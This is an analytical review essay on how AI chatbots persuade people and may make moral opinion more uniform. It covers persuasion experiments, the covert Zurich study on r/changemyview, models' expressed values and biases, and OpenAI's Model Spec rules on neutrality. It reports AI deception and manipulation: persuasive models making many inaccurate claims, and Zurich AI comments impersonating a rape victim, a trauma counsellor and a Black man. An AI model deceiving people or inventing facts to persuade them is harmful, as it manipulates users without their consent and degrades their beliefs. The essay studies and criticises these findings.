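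The researchers also estimated the effects of an AI that combined the most persuasive settings. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average AI in the study.

The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Study co-author David Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than the truth. The false claims more likely appear because a model made to produce more and more facts runs out of good ones. A developer who trains a model to persuade could therefore make it less truthful as a side effect.

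About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, very little of the effect remained after five to ten months. Political opinions may revert because people keep hearing opposing arguments, whereas few people are likely to hear new arguments for their conspiracy theory every week.

### Does talking help?

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had an AI argue against people's political views in four ways. Some versions tailored the message to the person, and some held a conversation designed to make the person think harder about the argument. All four changed attitudes compared with a control group, but neither tailoring nor interaction did much better than a single generic message.

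The two studies' findings on tailoring are consistent. Costello and colleagues had thought their chatbot worked because it answered each believer's own evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation had a small effect, but by "personalisation" they meant giving the model extra information, such as the person's age, party or initial reasons. The model without this information could still reply to whatever the person said. Their result therefore means that this information adds little once the model is already talking to the person.

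The studies found different effects of conversation, which added about 3 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. One explanation is that a small experiment could easily miss an effect of that size. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, unless they also used people's earlier ratings to reduce the noise.

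Argyle and colleagues used conversation to make people engage with an argument, while Hackenburg and colleagues' models could use each turn to add facts. Conversation may help mainly because it leaves room for more information. Researchers could test this by comparing a conversation with a written message that contains the same facts.

### Changing votes

People often have weak views about policies and may have firmer ones about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model that argued for Trump moved Harris's supporters about 1.5 points towards him. The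 effects in Canada and Poland were larger, at around 10 points.

Even the American effects were larger than what researchers usually find for video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Facts about policy again persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's character. Nature Asia (2025) reports that in all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The researchers had told the models to be truthful, so telling an AI to be truthful doesn't guarantee that it will be equally accurate on both sides of a dispute.

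Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In real life, many of them would probably have closed the window.

### Deliberative Polls as a standard

The size of a change in opinion doesn't show whether an AI misled people or helped them to think. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tries to judge the quality of the influence by comparing it with that of Deliberative Polls, which many people already regard as a good process. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six models, and the researchers compared the changes in their opinions with those in earlier polls on the same proposals.

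The political scientist James Fishkin devised the Deliberative Poll in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the public on an issue and invite them to meet, often for a weekend. Participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with each other. The organisers then survey them again. The change in their answers is supposed to show what the public would think if people had the time and information to consider the issue properly.

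Deliberative Polls have advantages as a standard for judging an AI's influence. Nobody in one is trying to lead participants to a particular conclusion, and participants hear from people who see the issue differently. If an AI consistently moved people in the opposite direction from a Deliberative Poll, its developer would need to explain why.

A match would be harder to interpret. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 50% to 60% in a Deliberative Poll and also after conversations with an AI. Poll participants may have learned something about the costs, while the AI may have flattered its users or invented a statistic. The averages could match even if different kinds of people changed their minds in each case. *DeliberationBench* acknowledges that matching results wouldn't show that the two processes work the same way, and that some forms of influence might be better than deliberation.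 It also advises against training models to match the polls.

The standard is even weaker for moral questions. A Deliberative Poll can show what a group of Americans concludes about factory farming after a weekend of discussion, but the animals affected can't take part. It would also be strange to treat the average change in a few hundred people's views as the right direction for everyone. The way participants change their minds seems a better model for an AI than the conclusions they reach. A developer could copy the poll's balanced briefing and opposing experts without aiming for any particular result.

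### The covert experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of the Reddit forum r/changemyview revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had spent months secretly posting AI-written comments there, well over a thousand in total. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The researchers used these deltas to measure persuasion.

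The researchers tested three versions of the AI. One wrote generic replies, one imitated comments that had earned deltas in the past, and one tailored its replies to the person's age, gender, politics and other traits, which another model had guessed from their posting history. According to the researchers' draft paper, the tailored replies earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the imitations 9%. These rates were three to six times the rate for human commenters.

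The draft is poor evidence that AI is several times more persuasive than people. The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to receive a human or an AI reply, and many human comments on Reddit are quick remarks made with little effort. The people who posted had also asked for someone to change their view. The small gap between the tailored and generic replies does fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about personalisation.

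In some comments, the AI also lied about who it was, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Some of the deltas may have been a response to these invented experiences rather than to an argument. This deception was manipulative even if the reasoning that came with it was good.

Nobody on the forum had consented, and its rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The researchers argued that the study was important and would have been impossible with consent, since people who know they are talking to an AI may react differently. They also said a person had reviewed every comment before it was posted. The moderators replied that the forum was a place for people to talk to each other, and that its members had not volunteered for an experiment.

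The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Lin and colleagues' participants, by contrast, knew the AI was trying to persuade them and still shifted their views, which makes it harder to argue that research on AI persuasion needs secrecy.

### How the effects compare

The table brings together some of the main results on human moral argument, AI moral argument, and AI argument about politics or conspiracy theories.

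| Persuader and subject | Study | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, moral | Horne and colleagues, a counterexample | Agreement with a principle | d = 0.79 at once, 0.59 after six hours |
| Human, moral | Schwitzgebel and colleagues, a class in 2017 | Share calling factory-farmed meat unethical | 14 points after about a week |
| Human, moral | The same class | Share of larger purchases with meat | 7 points over several weeks |
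| Human, moral | Kalla and Broockman, deep canvassing | Attitudes to unauthorised immigrants | d = 0.08 over at least four months |
| AI, moral | Krügel and colleagues (2023) | Share approving of pushing the stranger | 38 points between opposite kinds of advice |
| AI, moral | Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | Utilitarian score | d = 0.98 between opposite models, 0.73 after two weeks |
| AI, moral | Crabtree and colleagues | Agreement with transgender rights | About 0.1 standard deviations, uncertain after a week |
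| AI, political | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Agreement with a policy, 0–100 | 9.4 points at once |
| AI, political | Lin and colleagues, pro-Harris model | Preference between candidates, 0–100 | 3.9 points at once, about a third left after a month |
| AI, conspiracy theories | Costello and colleagues (2024), first experiment | Belief in the theory, 0–100 | 16.8 points, no measurable decline in two months |

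Ranking these rows by effect size would be a mistake because the studies made different comparisons. Krügel et al. and Lyu et al. compared people who had received opposite advice, so each kind of advice may account for only about half of the gap. The other studies compared persuasion with a control group.

The 14-point difference for the class on meat is not comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4 points, because the first is a difference in the share of people who agree and the second is a difference in an average rating.

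Converting the effects to Cohen's d would make them only slightly easier to compare. Costello and colleagues report a d of 1.15 for a 16.8-point change, which implies a standard deviation of about 15. That is small because they included only people who already believed the theory, so nobody started below the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 30, which a sample with a full range of views might have, the same change would give a d of 0.56.

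Kalla and Broockman's tiny effect looks better given when they measured it. An AI's effect of 0.3 standard deviations could fall below 0.08 within four months. The effect on meat purchases differs in kind from all the effects on ratings, because students had to change what they ate.

The most comparable results are those from deep canvassing and from Crabtree and colleagues' conversations about transgender rights. Both are standardised changes in attitudes to a disputed social issue, relative to a control group, and both are around 0.1. Hackenburg and colleagues' effect of 9.4 points would be about 0.3 on the same scale if ratings had a standard deviation of 30. AI may therefore change people's views more on ordinary policy questions than on moral disputes in which they have already taken sides, but these studies also used different models, instructions and participants. None of the rows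 compares a person and an AI arguing about the same moral question.

### From facts to principles

The finding that facts persuade is good news for anyone who wants an AI to correct false beliefs. Its implications for contested moral questions are less clear, because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what is right.

Facts can change a moral attitude that rests on a false belief. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that factual conversations also improved attitudes towards Jews among people who had viewed them unfavourably. The AI didn't need to argue that prejudice is wrong. Similarly, someone who thinks broiler chickens live in open fields may change their mind about eating them after learning how farms keep them.

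Appeals to values seem to add little to factual arguments. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested two kinds of AI conversation with Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In one, the AI tailored its arguments to their information, and in the other, to their values. Both reduced belief in the claims, with no significant difference between them. But the AI also checked the facts in both, and whether fraud took place is a factual question, so participants could change their minds without changing their values.

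The null result in *Just the facts* has a similar limitation. An AI that can't mention evidence has almost nothing relevant to say to someone who thinks the moon landing was fake. In a moral dispute, the same AI could still describe a parallel case or point out that two of the person's judgments conflict. Horne and colleagues' counterexample changed how strongly people endorsed a principle, even though it contained no evidence about the world.

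Disputes also differ in how much facts could settle. An AI arguing against factory farming can describe how the animals are kept and slaughtered and what the alternatives are, much of which will be new to the user. An AI arguing about abortion can report what is known about fetal development, but many people on both sides already know the main facts and disagree about what gives a fetus a right to life. More information may have little effect on them, or it may make someone give way only because they can't answer twenty claims at once.

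Researchers could test whether an AI changes people's moral views by means other than supplying facts. They could give all participants the same facts about a moral issue, then have an AI argue with half of the participants. Any further change in that half's views would have to come from the argument or from deference to the AI.

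## Studies of the views models express and the risk that moral opinion becomes uniform

If chatbots disagreed with each other as much as people do, their influence on moral opinion would partly cancel out. One user would hear a case against eating meat and another a case for it. But if most chatbots lean the same way, their influence adds up. It therefore matters which moral views chatbots express and how much those views differ between different companies' chatbots.

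### Claude and the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries the same questions about subjects such as religion, gender and politics. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) put 55 of these questions to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and compared its answers with averages from 90 countries. Anthropic trains Claude partly by having it judge and revise its own answers against written principles, which the company calls a constitution. Pourdavood wanted to know whether this method corrects the Western slant of the text that models learn from, or adds to it.

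Claude's answers were most like those of Germany (a correlation of 0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th (0.77) and Libya last (0.28). On 31 of the 47 questions that Claude answered more than once, its answer lay outside the range of the national averages.

| Is this justifiable? (1–10, where 10 is "always") | Claude | National averages |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 10 | 1.1 to 9.0 |
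| Sex before marriage | 10 | 1.1 to 8.8 |
| The death penalty | 1 | 1.7 to 7.2 |
| Parents beating children | 1 | 1.2 to 6.0 |

Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions that no human population holds. This is less striking than it sounds, because the study compares a single respondent with country averages. A country could average 10 on homosexuality only if everybody in it answered 10, and many people probably did in the country that averaged 9.0. Pourdavood also chose the questions on which countries differ most, and Claude was not at the extreme on all of them, since it gave prostitution and casual sex a 5.

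Claude's answers are more consistent than those of people within any country. It gave the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 questions, whereas two Germans will often disagree. Millions of people who ask Claude about homosexuality therefore get essentially the same opinion.

Few users ask for a number from 1 to 10, so Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family asks what to do after their 19-year-old son comes out as gay. Claude presented several views but leaned towards one in 61% of the 715 replies, gave a clear recommendation in another 30%, and weighed the views equally in 5%. On subjects such as abortion and euthanasia, it gave a clear recommendation in only 13% of replies, but still leaned towards one view in 76%. A separate instance of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the replies, but a human coder agreed with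 39 of a sample of 40 classifications.

Starting the request with "I'm writing to you from Egypt", or naming one of 11 other countries instead, made almost no difference to the values behind the advice. A single sentence is a weak hint about someone's culture, and a longer description might have had more effect. It's also unclear how much the advice should change. A parent in Egypt may need to hear about legal dangers that a parent in Sweden doesn't face, but those dangers are facts, and Claude could mention them without valuing the son any less.

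The study can't establish whether the constitution amplified a cultural bias, because Pourdavood tested only Claude models and didn't compare them with a model trained without a constitution. The constitution has also changed since its first version, from a list of short, precise rules to a document that favours good judgment and broad values (*Living constitutions*, 2026). Pourdavood matched the survey questions to the older rules, so newer Claude models may answer differently.

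Whether a model answers depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 15% of the time when told to pick the option that best represented its view and 44% of the time without that instruction, though the answers it did give barely changed. Claude Haiku 4.5, which declined the survey in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, answered nearly all of Pourdavood's questions, and its answers closely matched Sonnet's.

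### How far companies' models agree

Models from different companies can agree on most moral questions. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 on 500 short moral cases. On average, two models gave the same verdict 91% of the time, and two people did so 88% of the time.

The models' reasons were much more alike than people's. Each person or model that judged an act wrong chose one or more of ten principles to explain why, such as harm, justice or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number either chose. If one chose harm and justice, and the other chose harm and respect, the overlap would be about 0.33. In everyday cases, the average overlap was 0.69 between models and 0.42 between people.

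People agreed on 88% of the verdicts, so most of these cases were not contested. The human verdicts also came from only five people, with three judging each case. Models might disagree more on abortion or eating meat.

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) looked at how Spain and Germany should divide their welfare budgets. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok all departed from the actual budgets in similar ways, even though DeepSeek is Chinese and the others are American. The paper attributes this to training data, which covers housing and youth unemployment much more than pensions.

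There is also evidence that models differ. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave a wide range of models a questionnaire based on Haidt's theory of moral foundations, which include care, loyalty and purity. The models relied on different foundations from one another and from the American public, and the differences were larger among more capable models. This is hard to reconcile with Machidon and colleagues' finding that models gave similar reasons. The results may differ partly because Machidon and colleagues compared three leading models on specific cases, while Kirgis compared many models on general values.

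### Existing and new policies

Chatbots also seem to share a preference for the status quo. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, gave chatbots pairs of policy dilemmas that differed only in which option was the current policy. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair about a rule that would stop wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises a political staffer against introducing the rule, but when the rule is already in force, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

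The researchers wrote 24 scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. Each scenario had two versions, one with a new plan and one with an existing plan. They gave both versions to six chatbots with the size of the trade-off set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, which produced 28,800 answers. The chatbots backed the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation.

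ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a chatbot backing a plan were 7.5 times higher when the plan already existed. The two averages imply a ratio of about 4.5 (70/30 divided by 34/66), so the higher figure probably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios. Advice about recipes and home heating showed no clear bias of this kind.

People also have a status quo bias. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large national sample rated a town layout lower when it was planned than when it already existed, although the descriptions were otherwise identical. Models may have learned this bias from human writing and then exaggerated it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments on moral dilemmas in which models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

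Some caution about change is reasonable, since new policies cost money to introduce and may have unexpected effects. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes says the bias might be good in areas such as proven medical advice. But a 36-point gap is hard to explain this way, and a chatbot with the same bias in 1800 would presumably have been slow to recommend abolishing slavery.

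Despite the bias, not every change of wording alters a model's answer. Doering and Norman, in *A FASPE Perspective on LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that most of the older models they tested gave the same recommendation however the researchers rephrased a dilemma. The Waterloo team instead varied which option counts as a change, which people also treat as relevant.

The bias could increase or reduce the variety of moral opinion. If it extends to moral laws, users would tend to hear reasons to keep their own country's law on euthanasia, whether it permits or bans the practice. Differences between countries would then last longer, but people who wanted to reform the law would find it harder to persuade others in their country.

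### Narrower wording and narrower belief

Homogenization here means that the views in a population become less varied because many people consult the same few models. Most of the evidence concerns writing. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, summarise two of the main experiments. Doshi and Hauser found that people who received story ideas from an AI wrote stories that readers judged more creative but that were more alike. Padmakumar and He found that essays became less varied when people wrote them with a model trained on human feedback.

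*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the stronger claim that different companies' models answer open-ended requests so similarly that they threaten human creativity. It reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers fell into two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found the river in 80.5% of answers but no second large group, only many less common comparisons, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier.

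Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly that nobody had asked people for metaphors about time, and that many people would also say "a river." *Artificial Hivemind* had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be less alike. Even answers that expressed different ideas passed its similarity threshold 20% to 32% of the time. Some extra similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this, so they conclude that the paper's case is unproven rather than wrong.

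Nakayashiki and Watanabe did compare models with people. They used passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes in 120 web documents, and asked 18 models to rank the sentences in the same documents by importance. In a typical document of 70 sentences, two readers who each marked 14 had about 4 in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had about 9. Much of this overlap comes from where sentences appear and how long they are. After correcting for that, a typical pair of models still agreed more than twice as much as two readers did, and pairs of 2026 models agreed about three times as much as pairs from 2024. The task did not involve ethics, but a model that answers a moral question also has to pick out what matters, and different models may increasingly pick out the same things.

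None of these studies measured belief. Many people could object to a new abortion law in the same AI-written phrases but for different reasons. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that people can use the same words without sharing an opinion. When groups included many AI agents, the human members settled on a common description but agreed with it less.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that narrowing people's language also narrows the concepts they think with. In the best-known experiment on the link between language and thought, by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), participants wrote about social media with an AI assistant that favoured one side. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites this experiment as evidence that writing with a model can influence people's opinions. If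 everyone's assistant favoured the same side, people's opinions could become more alike, along with their writing.

The evidence that AI models make moral views more uniform is still indirect. Lyu and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, and each moved people towards its own moral theory, so one version with many users could plausibly move them all the same way. A direct test would give one group access to the same model for several months, then compare how much moral views vary within that group and within a group without access.

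### Feedback between users and models

Users also influence models, because companies train new versions partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. Qiu and colleagues worry that models could learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn them again with more confidence.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes observations and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which users treat as independent evidence. But the result already includes each user's own belief, so users count that belief twice. They then report their inflated confidence to the AI, and the cycle repeats.

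Whether the group reaches the truth depends on how much the AI and its users trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. Let N − 1 be the number of users. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is more than 1, the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer. If it is less than 1, observations lead everyone toward the truth. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so a slight increase in either weight would lead the group to a wrong answer.

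That suggests that a billion users could easily be enough to create the danger, but Qiu and colleagues note that people give each individual's opinion less weight as a group grows. The model also leaves out conversations between users and anything the AI learns from other sources.

The researchers then simulated 100 people who held views taken from r/changemyview and repeatedly consulted an AI that had access to the group's views. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. However, a single small model, GPT-4.1 nano, played both the people and the AI, so the convergence may partly reflect the model's tendency to agree with its own output.

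Finally, they examined 837,989 real conversations with older ChatGPT models. Over about a year, the variety of concepts in users' messages about morality, politics and religion fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could test, as the feedback theory predicts. When they followed the heaviest users individually, they estimated a fall in variety after updates in all six analyses, but only two estimates were statistically significant.

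Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence. It is also weak because the range of subjects people ask about is a poor measure of how varied their beliefs are. Someone who asks ten probing questions about euthanasia uses a narrower range of concepts than someone who asks about ten different subjects, but may well have thought harder and changed their mind more often.

### How quickly opinions could converge

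Suppose that each time people consult a model, their views move a fraction w of the way towards the view it expresses, m. Someone whose view is x moves to (1 − w)x + wm. The distance between any two people's views is multiplied by 1 − w, so the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is multiplied by (1 − w)². If w is 0.1, each round leaves 81% of the variance, and five rounds leave 0.81⁵, or about 35%.

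In the earlier example about factory-farmed chicken, ratings had an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 30. If the model's view is 70, five rounds raise the average to about 52 and cut the standard deviation to about 18. The standard deviation would fall by the same amount wherever the model's view lay on the scale.

This assumes that people never drift back toward their original views, but the effects of most conversations fade. If people drift halfway back after each round, the variance settles at about 83% of its starting value, compared with about 28% if they drift only a tenth of the way back. How long an AI's influence lasts may therefore matter more than how much a single conversation changes people's views.

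The formula also assumes that everyone hears the same view. A model that tells users whatever they want to hear could move their views further apart.

### Why shared errors matter

One reason to value a variety of opinions is that people who judge independently can correct each other's mistakes. If 101 people vote independently on a question that has a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. If all 101 instead copy one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

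Even a little copying makes the majority much less reliable. If 21 people copy the source and the other 80 judge for themselves, the majority is right about 71% of the time, because the 80 usually can't outvote the 21 when the source is wrong.

A better source doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If everyone copies a source that is right 90% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the group's collective accuracy falls from 98% to 90%. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite a similar result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that decision-makers who all use one algorithm can do worse collectively even when it is more accurate than any of them.

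People seem willing to copy an AI's mistakes. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) reports a study in which people accepted an AI's wrong answers 80% of the time.

The theorem is harder to apply to moral questions. It assumes that there is a right answer, which some philosophers deny for moral questions, and that people are right more often than not. If each of the 101 people had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, and copying almost any source would be better than following the majority. People's moral judgments are also far from independent, because people share newspapers, schools and churches. A popular chatbot adds to the copying that already goes on, and it could lead people who would otherwise have made different mistakes to make the same ones.

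### Several models, more views and balanced answers

Consulting more than one model would help if the models made different mistakes, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Kirgis found that models differ in their moral foundations, but the six chatbots in the Waterloo experiments had much the same bias. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors on multiple-choice tests become more alike as the models become more capable. Constantin mentions an app, Moot, in which five AI personas vote on a user's decision. If all five run on the same model, a unanimous vote may be little better evidence than one opinion.

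A better reply is that a chatbot may present more views than a user's neighbours do. Suppose that in two villages of equal size, 10% of people in one and 90% in the other think eating meat is wrong. After a year with the same chatbot, the figures are 30% and 70%. The villages have become more alike, but each now contains more disagreement. Opinion across both villages is still evenly split, so two people chosen at random are as likely to disagree as before.

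The overall variety of opinion could still fall. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a model instructed to be neutral weakened echo chambers in groups of simulated people and also pulled extreme opinions towards the middle. Real people might change their opinions less than the simulated people did.

Agreement is not a loss if people agree on the truth. Few would want to bring back the variety of opinion about slavery that existed in 1800. But if people agree because they consulted the same source, their agreement is little evidence that the source was right, since they could have adopted its mistakes in the same way. There would also be fewer people left to point out those mistakes.

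Balanced answers can also make moral opinion more uniform. If they draw everyone towards the middle of the scale, the variance falls just as fast as if the model argued for one side. A balanced answer also gives millions of people the same short list of reasons, which may be incomplete. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) gave six models the profiles of 978 real survey respondents and found that the models' answers varied less than the respondents' own. A model whose answers understate how much people differ may leave unusual positions out of its summary. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) warns that neutrality can make the dominant view seem like the normal one.

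Developers could vary the reasons a model gives. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' metaphors more diverse, and it might also diversify the moral considerations they raise. A model could also begin with the user's own reasons, so that a farmer and a vegan would have different conversations about chicken. But Qiu and colleagues point out that tailoring a model to each user can replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

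## What developers instruct and what users say they want

Whether a chatbot takes sides on a moral question depends partly on how its developer trains it. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The document's policy on persuasion has changed considerably since the first version in May 2024.

### From changing no minds to having no agenda

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed ten default behaviours, one of which was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The model was supposed to inform people without influencing them. If the facts contradicted a user's view, the model should still state them, but acknowledge that the user could believe whatever they liked.

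OpenAI illustrated its rule with a user who insists that the Earth is flat. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* reports that the model might reply, "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" Tom's Guide's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT rule book* quotes Luiza Jarovsky, who runs an AI training company, calling the rule a slippery slope to dangerous misinformation.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that it is good when information changes someone's mind, and that a user who asks for a counterargument should get one. Mowshowitz also criticised OpenAI's model answer to a question about whether fentanyl is bad. The answer was accurate, but it implied at length that the drug is bad without saying so. An AI system that isn't allowed to state a conclusion can still lead people to one through hints, which are harder to argue with than an openly stated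 opinion.

OpenAI later moved towards intellectual freedom, which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes as the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. In the 27 October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a user writes that taxes are bad and challenges the model to change their mind. OpenAI labels a reply that argues for taxes as correct and "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" as incorrect, although the second is close to what it had recommended saying to the flat-Earther.

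The 2025 text instead forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own. Steering includes psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and leaving out certain viewpoints. It also includes refusing to discuss controversial topics, because OpenAI thinks a refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. OpenAI justifies the rule by saying that forming opinions is "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity".

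### The chicken question under OpenAI's rules

For moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the 2025 text tells the model to describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The text makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations. If a user asks whether slavery should be legal or whether genocide is justified, the model should clearly say these are wrong.

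Of the four policies described at the start, OpenAI rules out declining and unprompted advocacy. It tells its models to give a balanced answer when a user asks whether it is wrong to eat factory-farmed chicken. It treats requests for the model's own opinion similarly. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, one approved reply is that it has no opinion but can present several. But if the user asks for an argument that eating chicken is wrong, OpenAI wants the model to write one.

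OpenAI applies the same restraint to personal decisions. In one example, a user isn't sure they still like their boyfriend and asks whether to break up with him. In the approved reply, the assistant says only the user can decide and asks when their feelings began to change. OpenAI rejects the reply "Honestly? Yes" because it answers the question for the user. In another example, someone asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, and OpenAI rejects a pro-adoption answer because of its "overly moralistic tone".

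These rules themselves depend on moral judgments. The exception covers human rights, so it can't apply to chickens, however strong the case against factory farming is. OpenAI also tells the model to give each view attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. Evidence can't settle the purely moral part of a dispute, so for that part the model can only go by how widely each view is accepted. In a country where most people eat meat, a model following this rule would give their view more space.

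OpenAI admits that the principle may be controversial, since the model may stay neutral on things some people find morally wrong. It argues that the goal of an AI assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

### Who can change the default

Users and developers can override the default of objectivity, but only explicitly. A model shouldn't start arguing for veganism because a user seems likely to enjoy the argument. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that people need to be able to see when the model has changed its stance.

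However, OpenAI lets developers who build apps on its models instruct the models to take a side, and it acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction. The 2025 text gives the example of an app that always opposes affirmative action. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some forms of intentional deception, but it generally gives developers a lot of freedom. An animal charity could presumably offer a recipe app that argues against buying chicken. OpenAI does promise never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

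### Can a company avoid judging morality?

OpenAI's March 2026 explanation also gives a broader reason for restraint. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If it trained them to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should therefore get one without having to justify the business ethically.

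This argument is about which requests a model should fulfil, but it also applies to opinions. A company whose chatbot told hundreds of millions of people that eating meat is wrong would also be ruling on what is moral.

OpenAI can't completely avoid making moral judgments. Someone at the company decided that slavery is a settled question and euthanasia an open one, and that a preference for adopting dogs is moralistic. The company concedes that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value judgments, and that a more intelligent model wouldn't remove the need for them. The best defence of its position is that it makes a limited number of these judgments and publishes them, so people can object. If a model gave its own verdict on every moral question, outsiders would find it much harder to tell which moral views it was spreading.

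Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and most of the models tested in *MillStone* rarely refused to pick a side.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

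OpenAI's main rules on moral questions seem to have changed little. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should still approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and that it shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, also reports that the model can take a side when asked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The company's highest-level commitments are unchanged, including those against allowing its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy.

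Under OpenAI's new guidance on human agency, the model should help people understand their situation, and choose and act for themselves. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes a user who asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to place the order without comment or to refuse. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait.

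A model could also remind users of their own moral commitments. Suppose a user said last month that they wanted to stop buying factory-farmed meat, and now asks for a chicken curry recipe. The model could ask whether they want to make an exception. This would be much easier to defend than arguing for someone else's view.

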